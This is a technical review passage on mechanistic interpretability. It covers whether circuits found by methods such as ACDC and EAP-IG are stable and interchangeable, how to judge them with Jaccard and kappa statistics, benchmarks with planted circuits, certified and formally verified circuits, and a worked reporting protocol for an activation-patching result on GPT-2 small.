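Two circuits with few edges in common may still compute the same thing. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word. This rule is the same for every prompt, so differences between circuits can't come from differences in the task.

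They drew the words from four bands according to how often each word appears in the models' training data, and added a mixed control condition. They sampled three sets of prompts for each of the five conditions and ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on the words used to find it.

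In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of only 0.366, compared with 0.385 for circuits found with different prompts from the same band. Most of the difference between circuits was therefore unrelated to word frequency.

### The transfer test

To check what the differing edges do, Makou and colleagues started with a strict core, the edges found in all five conditions. They then added edges from one condition's circuit and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the other four.

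| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Gain on own condition (points) | Gain on other conditions (points) | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

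Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. If the added edges had been specialised for rare words, for example, they should have helped much less with common words.

The edges that Makou and colleagues added probably included some that two, three or four conditions share, although they describe these edges as specific to one condition. The gains match the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuits, yet they also report that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. If the added edges did include shared ones, the test shows that whole circuits transfer between bands, but not that the edges unique to one band help on the others.

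The strict core recovers 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. A looser core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

Circuits transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the reverse. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92.1% on the two higher-frequency bands, but circuits from the higher bands scored only 71.7% on the lower ones. Rarer words are harder for every circuit, but this doesn't explain the whole gap, since the lower-band circuits scored 80% and 86% on their own bands. Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words kept more edges. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, circuits again transferred well, but the asymmetry reversed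 in four of the five models.

They also ran a check that doesn't depend on circuits. They replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from another prompt and tested whether the model then gave the other prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. The swaps worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer, so they are better evidence that the model represents the answer the same way for all bands than that it finds the answer the same way.

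### A control with two rules

To check whether their test could detect specialisation, Makou and colleagues built a case where it exists. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After the first cue, the model must copy a word from the prompt, as before. After the second, it must give the answer it memorised in training for a query word and ignore the rest of the prompt.

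Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not the memorised rule, and disabling the MLPs did the opposite. This confirmed, before any circuit search, that the two rules depended on different parts of those six models.

The same procedure then found clear differences in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on one another's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

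This makes the word-frequency result much more convincing. The control is an easy case, though, because one rule depends on attention heads and the other on MLPs. Two mechanisms in a pretrained model might share most of their components and differ only at certain token positions. The main experiment could miss such a difference, since ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all positions at once.

### Keeping connections or whole components

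An analyst can test a circuit by keeping only its selected edges, which Makou and colleagues call edge-level evaluation. In source-level evaluation, the analyst keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a circuit has 20 components with 50 outgoing edges each, and the search selected two from each, edge-level evaluation keeps 40 edges and source-level evaluation keeps 1,000.

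Makou and colleagues found that the strict core's accuracy was 22 points higher under source-level than edge-level evaluation in the smallest model, and 85 points higher in the largest, where the core scored only 12% at edge level. An analyst using source-level evaluation could therefore have mistaken a badly incomplete circuit for a nearly perfect one. These increases don't apply to the complete circuits, which had less room to improve.

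Source-level evaluation can test whether certain heads suffice for a task, but it can't show whether two sets of connections perform the same function.

### Do the circuits fail on the same prompts?

Mahale disputes that different circuits are interchangeable. In a prompt-by-prompt comparison of circuits from different settings, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. This agreement is less substantial than it sounds, because circuits that are often right will often agree by chance.

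Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. Suppose two circuits each get 80 of 100 prompts right. By chance, both would be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 68 prompts, kappa is 0. If they agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If they fail on exactly the same 20 prompts, kappa is 1.

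Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015. Kappa was between 0.016 and 0.047 within every group of equal-sized circuits, even though raw agreement rose from 52% to 92% as the circuits became more accurate. Mahale concludes that the circuits are "functionally uncorrelated" and therefore can't be versions of one mechanism.

A low kappa is not enough to show that two circuits use different mechanisms, because kappa measures whether their errors coincide. Suppose two circuits each get 95 of 100 prompts right but fail on different prompts. They both give the right answer on 90 prompts, yet kappa is −0.05. The circuits could use the same mechanism and each lack a different minor edge that matters for only a few prompts.

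A low kappa is even weaker evidence of different mechanisms when the circuits are inaccurate, as many of Mahale's smallest ones were. Two circuits that can't do the task may make unrelated errors even if the model has only one way of doing it.

The kappa calculation may also have compared outputs on different prompts. Kappa is meaningful only if both circuits are run on the same prompts, but about four-fifths of the pairs in Mahale's grid have different seeds and therefore different samples of prompts. Mahale doesn't describe a common test set for this comparison. If the calculation matched prompts by their position in each sample, kappa would be close to zero for pairs with different seeds, however similarly the circuits behaved. Recalculating kappa for pairs with the same seed and prompt wording would settle this.

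### Whether the two studies conflict

Makou and colleagues calculated the same statistic. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. Kappa was between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands, and near zero for circuits from the same band. If a low kappa proved that two circuits used different mechanisms, repeated searches on the same band would have found mechanisms that differed more than those from different bands, which is hard to believe. The same-band circuits came from different samples of prompts, so a mismatch between test prompts might also explain their near-zero kappa.

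The two studies' numbers therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Makou and colleagues varied the words in the prompts, but used one main search method, one kind of replacement value and one threshold for each model. Their circuits had hundreds or thousands of edges, and most performed the task well. Mahale varied the method's settings and kept many small, inaccurate circuits. The two studies also used different models and tasks. Makou and colleagues show that searches with the same settings can return different but interchangeable circuits, but this does not show that changing the output metric or the replacement value is equally harmless.

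An analyst could compare the circuits directly by running accurate ones from Mahale's grid on the same new IOI sentences, then testing each circuit with the replacement values used to find the others. Circuits that work only with the values used to find them would be unlikely to share a single mechanism.

### Redundant and backup components

Redundancy explains how a search can find many good circuits in one model. Suppose a behaviour needs 10 particular edges, plus either edge from each of 10 pairs. Then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different circuits of 20 edges work. Two of them chosen at random share 15 edges on average, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.6. With 20 pairs, more than a million circuits work, and the index falls to 0.5.

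ACDC has to pick one edge from each such pair, and the edges that varied between bands in the copying experiment do seem to have been borderline. Makou and colleagues ranked all edges with EAP-IG, which the ACDC search did not use. Edges found in only one condition typically ranked too low to be included in a circuit with as many edges as ACDC's, while edges in the strict core typically ranked well above that cutoff.

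When the researchers disabled one circuit and kept all the other edges, accuracy fell to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest. The remaining edges therefore didn't contain another complete copying circuit, at least with the replacement values the researchers used. The circuits probably contained some edges that the task requires and others that can substitute for one another.

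Backup components create a different problem, because a model may use them only after an intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when an analyst ablates one layer of attention heads, a later layer can take over its role. A component's direct contribution to the output can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of ablating it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in its later layers.

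A circuit test replaces activations across most of the model, so it may trigger backup heads that do little in a normal run. Two circuits could then pass the test equally well, one containing the head the model normally uses and the other containing its backup. Passing therefore shows that the model can do the task with that circuit, but doesn't establish that it usually does.

### Many explanations for one small network

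Nobody can check every possible circuit in a large language model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check completely. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tried every circuit in it and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data.

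They then looked for logic gates that matched the neurons in each circuit. Suppose a neuron's value is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one input is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. An analyst who counts values above 0.3 as "on" will conclude that the neuron computes OR, and one who uses a threshold of 0.7 will conclude that it computes AND. Choices like this gave an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations for each circuit, or 45,543 in all.

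The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that carried out their steps. Both algorithms passed a test in which the researchers swapped internal values and checked whether the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. The network contained 159 perfect matches in total. Méloux and colleagues apply the statistical term "non-identifiable" to explanations of a network, meaning that the available evidence can't determine them uniquely.

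As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

All 85 XOR circuits would pass a transfer test, because each gives the right answer on every kind of input. Good transfer is therefore evidence against specialisation, but it doesn't show which of the possible algorithms the network uses.

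Part of this dispute is about what counts as a different mechanism. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Makou and colleagues would treat the second case as one mechanism with several circuits. Makou and colleagues' definition makes sense for a researcher who wants to know how a model copies words, but location matters as much as the algorithm to an engineer who plans to disable the attention heads responsible.

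Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that small networks trained on logic gates differ greatly from language models. They also consider whether explanations need to be unique, since one that predicts the effects of new interventions can be useful even if others do so equally well. Preferring the smallest circuit wouldn't solve the problem, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

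### Models with a known mechanism

A mismatch with the published circuit for indirect object identification is hard to interpret because that circuit is an imperfect standard. In *CircuitKIT*, one of six search methods produced a circuit for this task with a perfect faithfulness score, but none of the published heads were among that circuit's top heads. The method may have failed, or it may have found another way to produce the behaviour. The comparison also covers only the top heads. The full circuit keeps most of the model, so it may well contain some of the published heads, ranked lower.

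A model with a known mechanism provides a better reference. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to contain chosen circuits. The training works as follows:

1. Assign each step of a known program to a component of the transformer.
2. Swap an assigned component's activation for its value on another input. Penalise the transformer if its output differs from the program's output after the same swap.
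3. Swap the activation of a component that has no assigned step. Penalise the transformer if its output changes.
4. Penalise wrong answers when nothing has been swapped.

The third step matters because without it, a transformer could do part of the computation outside its intended circuit. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that components outside the circuit often affected the output when this step was omitted.

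They then tested how well search methods recovered the planted edges in 16 of these models. ACDC and EAP-IG did about equally well, while plain EAP did poorly. The gradients in these models were very small, perhaps because of how they were trained, so EAP might do better in ordinary models.

Even when a model is trained to have a known circuit, the circuit is known only for a certain kind of intervention. Replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with their mean, or with activations from other inputs, barely changes the output. Setting them to zero can change it, because the training allows these components to contribute a constant amount.

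In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size in ten InterpBench models. They ran each search method on 30 samples of prompts and measured how often the resulting circuits gave the full model's answer on new prompts. On seven of the ten tasks, EAP-IG found 25 to 30 different circuits whose agreement with the model averaged 100%. Each model has only one planted mechanism, so these results support the view that many circuits can reflect a single mechanism.

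However, if the task needs far fewer edges than the searches kept, two circuits could share all the useful edges and differ only in the rest. To reproduce the planted computation, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing edge of the planted components, which turned 30 listed edges into 587 in one model. They then let each search keep the same number of edges.

Known mechanisms can also show that circuits differ because one method is bad. On one task, EAP circuits matched the model's answers only 26% of the time, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size always matched them, so the two sets don't describe the model equally well.

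The score can also lead an analyst to choose the wrong circuit. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits on four tasks in ordinary trained models. When the replacement values were activations from other prompts, the circuit with the better KL faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often on new prompts in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method. The average drop in agreement was at most two percentage points. They used 100 test prompts per task, so many of these reversals depended on only a few answers.

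Replacing activations with zero caused much larger errors. In one InterpBench model, the score ranked an altered circuit above the planted one in 72% of comparisons, and these altered circuits matched the model's answers 61 points less often on average. Geng and colleagues blame the replaced activations for creating conditions that suit the wrong circuit. They took 100 misranked pairs from all their tasks and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and the corrections held on new prompts. The restored activations may supply information that a circuit couldn't compute itself, so restoring them is a way to diagnose the problem, not a better way to score circuits.

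Geng and colleagues judge circuits by their answers, and acknowledge that a circuit can give the right answers without recovering the mechanism. InterpBench allows a stricter check, because an analyst can also compare a circuit with the one planted in the model. But each of its models implements only one algorithm, so the benchmark can't show how often a large language model actually has two mechanisms for the same task.

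## Fixed standards, reported ranges and stability guarantees

Researchers have proposed three general remedies for results that depend on the analyst's settings: agreeing on one set of settings, reporting results across many, or proving that a result holds under a stated range of changes. Agreeing on settings works if everyone is asking the same question. Reporting a range is informative if the settings are interchangeable, and a proof helps if it covers the changes readers worry about.

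### Fixing the settings

The MIB benchmark is a common standard for comparing circuit-finding methods. Mueller and colleagues chose five models and four tasks, including IOI and arithmetic. For each task they fixed the prompts, the altered prompts that supply replacement activations, and the scoring metrics. They keep one test set private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

The benchmark also avoids depending on a single cutoff. Researchers submit circuits of several sizes, or a score for every component, and the benchmark averages faithfulness over circuit size. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a fraction k of the model, the two scores are

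$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR means that the circuits perform the task well, and a low CMD means that they behave like the full model. Suppose method A's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.9 at nearly every size, while method B's reach 1.3 because they leave out harmful heads. A scores about 0.9 on CPR and 0.1 on CMD, and B scores about 1.3 and 0.3, so B is better at finding components that help with the task, while A is better at reproducing the full model's behavior.

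When everything else is fixed, a difference in score comes from the method, so Mueller and colleagues could show that attribution methods and learned masks did best at locating circuits on their tasks. A public competition later used the same set-up. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries did particularly well if they combined several methods or filtered out components whose effects were unstable.

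None of this shows that the fixed settings are right. If analysts all explained the shop's revenue from a baseline of zero price and zero sales, they would agree to split the credit equally between price and sales, even if the shop's price had stayed the same. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the altered prompts and the metric define the task. They also found, as they expected, that circuits did best when the search used the same kind of replacement value as the benchmark.

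A model with a known circuit offers a partial check. MIB includes one such model, from InterpBench, and the methods ranked differently on how well they recovered its circuit than on CMD. Published circuits are a less reliable standard. On the docstring task, Geng and colleagues' reference circuit scored only 34% for matching the model's answers, and several search methods found circuits that scored higher.

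A standards body would also have to decide which settings to fix. In Mahale's grid, the combination of replacement value and corrupted prompt accounted for 78.8% of the variance in log circuit size, and the output metric accounted for 0.7%. But the metric had the largest effect on the written claims. Fixing only the settings that changed the circuits most would therefore have left most of the disagreement between claims.

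### A minimum for stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers publish stability figures with every circuit. The analyst resamples the prompts at least 100 times, finds a circuit each time and calculates the mean Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean is above 0.8, but they describe this threshold as tentative and want the field to discuss it. Analysts would still publish circuits that don't meet the threshold, with a warning.

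For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means that two circuits share about 89% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues' circuits averaged 0.561 under this kind of resampling. In their bootstrap results, only one combination of task and model passed, and its circuit had a single edge.

The threshold should be paired with a figure for circuit size, because large circuits overlap by chance. Two random selections of 90% of a model's components have an expected index of about 0.82, so they would pass. The threshold can also reject circuits that work, because a search that keeps one edge from each redundant pair can return different circuits that are each sufficient.

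Resampling prompts measures only sampling noise. If a gradient estimate misses the same important head in every sample, the resulting circuit will be stable but lack that head. Méloux and colleagues therefore also recommend that analysts justify their settings, test other settings, and disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. For noisy corruptions, they recommend repeating the search at several noise strengths.

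### Mahale's acceptance rule

Mahale's rule applies to the written claim instead of the edges. The filer, such as a company documenting an AI system, lists the defensible specifications and cites a source for each option. Published code then turns each resulting circuit into a claim. If N specifications give a claim and n_c of them give claim c, the claim is acceptable at tolerance α only if

$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

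Suppose 17 of 20 specifications place a behaviour in early layers and three place it in late layers. The most common claim covers 85% of them, so it passes at a tolerance of 20% but fails at 10%. Two specifications drawn at random would still disagree 27% of the time. In Mahale's own study, the most common claim covered 41.1%, far below the 80% needed at the loosest tolerance considered.

The result depends on which settings the filer lists. If all three "late layers" results used the same output metric, the filer could leave that metric out and report 17 out of 17. The filer could also add 30 near-copies of specifications that gave "early layers", which would raise the share to 47 out of 50, or 94%. Requiring citations prevents invented options, but it doesn't ensure that the list is complete or determine how much weight each option should get.

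Weights can also shift by accident. Comprehensiveness, one of Mahale's four metrics, made up a quarter of the planned grid but 52% of the specifications that produced a claim, because the other metrics failed far more often. Mahale's protocol requires filers to disclose such losses. An independent body could go further by fixing the list and its weights before anyone sees the results.

Mixing specifications that answer different questions causes a deeper problem. Suppose an analyst runs ten specifications that alter the second "John" in the IOI sentence and ten that alter the opening names. The first ten all identify the heads that select which name to copy, and the other ten all identify the heads that copy it. Each claim then holds in only 50% of the specifications and fails the rule, although all 20 results may be correct. If the analyst makes a separate claim for each question and tests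 it only on the relevant ten specifications, both claims reach 100%. The rule is therefore most useful within a group of specifications that answer the same question.

A filer can also pass by making a vaguer claim. Mahale tested six versions of the claim with different amounts of detail, and the least detailed did best: its most common claim covered 72.9%. A vague claim may be all the evidence supports, but one like "the behaviour arises somewhere in the model" would always pass without giving a regulator any useful information. High agreement can also reflect a shared error, for instance when every specification relies on the same kind of gradient estimate.

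### Checklists and audits

Reporting the settings takes much less work than varying them. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for methods that divide a prediction among input features, including integrated gradients.

| Part of the checklist | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output explained; what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed; the baseline |
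| The method | How the method represents a missing feature; the path or sampling scheme; which mathematical properties hold; approximation error and seeds |
| The evidence | Whether the scores change when the model's weights are randomised; a test of faithfulness or stability; known weaknesses |

They see dependence on the baseline as a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only correct one. Their example checklist entry, for an image classifier, specifies a blurred baseline, a straight path with 200 steps and an integration error below 1%. A reader could repeat the calculation but wouldn't learn what another baseline would give. The entry also includes an insertion score of 0.74 but omits what filled the missing pixels, which can affect such scores.

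The checklist excludes mechanistic interpretability, but most items have an obvious counterpart in patching. Sarpong and Commey's advice on disagreements also applies to patching. Before concluding that two methods disagree, an analyst should check that they explain the same output in the same units, use comparable baselines and have small approximation errors.

Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared guidelines for auditing circuits. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn group operations. A third paper later found that both were partly correct, but that their methods made their results incomparable. For activation patching, Lan and colleagues suggest using several prompt distributions and tracking how the outcome varies.

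Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms, and debate guidelines that anyone could propose to revise. Software would trace the assumptions behind each claim, so that if one were refuted, the platform could flag every claim that depends on it. They point to biology, where a standard for gene-activity experiments specifies the minimum information researchers must report. The platform would need active users, whom they have yet to recruit. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and want guidelines to set only minimum requirements.

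### Guarantees against changes in the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove limits on how a circuit can change when someone edits the prompts or images used to find it. Their procedure works with any search method:

1. Delete each prompt at random with probability p, and search for a circuit using the prompts that remain.
2. Repeat this many times (they used 1,000) and count how often each edge appears.
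3. Keep an edge if the counts show that it appears with a probability above a threshold τ. Rule it out if it is absent with a probability above τ. Otherwise, abstain and leave it out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose τ is 0.95, p is 0.6, and someone replaces one prompt. In 60% of the random draws that prompt is missing anyway, so the replacement can't affect them. An edge that appeared 95% of the time must therefore still appear at least 55% of the time, which is a majority. With two replacements, only 36% of the draws leave out both, so the edge could lose its majority. The guarantee therefore covers one edit.

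Anani and colleagues say that the certified circuit stays unchanged, which is slightly more than this argument proves. An edge that falls from 95% to 55% keeps its majority but no longer passes the threshold, so a new run of the procedure would abstain on it. The proof does rule out an edge passing the threshold for inclusion in the circuit and later passing it for exclusion.

Tests on GPT-2 small used EAP-IG and 100 prompts per task. On IOI, ordinary EAP-IG circuits needed 30% of the model's edges to reach full accuracy, while certified circuits needed 12.9%, with a guarantee against nine edits. On greater-than, the share fell from 4% to 1%, with a guarantee against 50 edits. Such large guarantees require deleting 99% of the prompts in each draw, which leaves one on average. The extra computation can be small because the analyst can score each example once and reuse the scores. For an image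 classifier, 1,000 draws took 2.4 times as long as a single ordinary search.

In the image classifier's circuit for "digital watch", the neurons that the method abstained on mostly responded to hands and wrists. Some photographs of watches show no wrist, so whether the search included these neurons depended on the sample. If every photograph had shown a wrist, the method could have certified these neurons. The guarantee covers the stability of the search, so it does not remove mistakes that the search makes consistently.

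### Guarantees against changes in inputs and replacement values

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verification software, which calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network and bound the difference between their outputs. The circuit passes if

$$\| f_C(z \mid a) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

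Here f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit with the activations outside it set to a, Z is a region around chosen inputs, and δ is the largest difference allowed. In a second version, the inputs stay fixed and a can be any set of activations that inputs in the region can produce.

The baselines were ordinary searches, which check only sampled inputs or a single replacement value. The table shows what share of 100 ordinary circuits passed each test. Every circuit from the verified searches passed, and those circuits were similar in size to the ordinary ones.

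| Images | Passed for all inputs in the region | Found with zero, passed for all replacement values | Found with the mean, passed for all replacement values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% |

Replacing activations with their mean was no more reliable than replacing them with zero. On CIFAR-10, a verified search took about 50 minutes for the input guarantee and 90 minutes for the replacement guarantee, while an ordinary search took less than a second. All the networks tested were small image models, and current verification software can't handle large language models.

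Hadad and colleagues also prove when a search will find a circuit with no removable part, but there can be several such circuits. In one of their examples, a network combines the outputs of six components with XOR and always returns its second input, x₂. One circuit is a single component that outputs x₂. Another is a pair of components that output x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, which combine to give x₂. Both circuits are correct for every input, neither has a removable part, and they share no components.

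| Guarantee | What can change | What the analyst still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Certified circuits | Up to r of the prompts or images used in the search | Search method, corrupted prompts, replacement value, metric, cutoff, p and τ |
| Verified for inputs | Any input in the region | Region, replacement value, metric, size of components and δ |
| Verified for replacement values | Any activations that inputs in the region can produce | Region, test inputs, metric, size of components and δ |

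Only the last of these directly covers an analytic choice, and only within its region. A corrupted prompt that differs greatly from the original would usually fall outside that region. No guarantee in the table covers a change of output metric, so two analysts using different metrics could each prove that their circuit is stable and still disagree.

### A worked report for one patching result

Suppose an analyst wants to know which attention heads make GPT-2 small answer "Mary" instead of "John" because "John" appears twice in the prompt. The analyst should choose the settings before seeing any scores and list them at the start of the report.

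| What to state | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which heads carry information about which name is repeated? |
| Prompts | 500 IOI sentences: 250 for the search and 250 for confirmation |
| Corrupted prompt | The second "John" becomes "Mary" |
| Direction | Denoising, with activations from the clean run |
| Units and positions | The output of each head, patched at all positions together |
| Output metric | Logit difference, plus the logit of each name |
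| Approximation | Attribution patching, with the gradient from the corrupted run |
| Averaging and cutoff | Mean over prompts; keep heads with an absolute effect of at least 0.05 |
| Outside the scope | Heads that act alike in both prompts, such as any that recognise that a name comes next |

If the analyst then tests a circuit of edges, they should also report whether the test kept only the selected edges or every outgoing connection of the selected heads. Makou and colleagues note that most studies do the latter.

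The analyst should next vary the settings that don't change the question, such as the sample of prompts, the names and templates, the cutoff, and the choice between mean and median. Resampling the prompts 100 times requires no further model runs if the analyst has stored each head's score on each prompt. The analyst should report how often each head stays on the list.

Settings that change the question need separate results. For example, the analyst could alter the opening names, patch in the noising direction, or use a corrupted prompt that changes the correct name but not its place in the sentence. Testing the heads found with one corruption under the others shows whether the sets of heads are interchangeable. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used four kinds of corruption to find circuits in a protein model that recognises repeated sequences, then tested each circuit under the other three.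 The researchers concluded that the corruption affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism.

The analyst should next run exact patching on the 250 confirmation prompts. Heads selected for high scores on one sample tend to score lower on another, so reusing the search prompts would overstate their effects. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so the analyst can patch them all in 36,000 runs. In a larger model, the analyst can patch the selected heads, those just below the cutoff and a random sample of the rest. If none of 60 randomly chosen heads has an effect above the cutoff, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the remaining heads do.

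The analyst should also patch the confirmed heads together, in both directions, because backup heads can hide the effect of a single patch. Checking the two names' logits separately shows whether a patch restored "Mary" or only suppressed "John".

Suppose attribution patching selects nine heads, and exact patching confirms seven of them and finds one that the estimate missed. When the analyst resamples the exact scores, six of these eight heads pass the cutoff in at least 95 of 100 samples. The report should name those six as the finding, list the other two as uncertain, and record the two rejected heads as errors of the estimate. If changing the opening names selects different heads, the analyst should report those heads as the answer to a different question, not as a failed replication.
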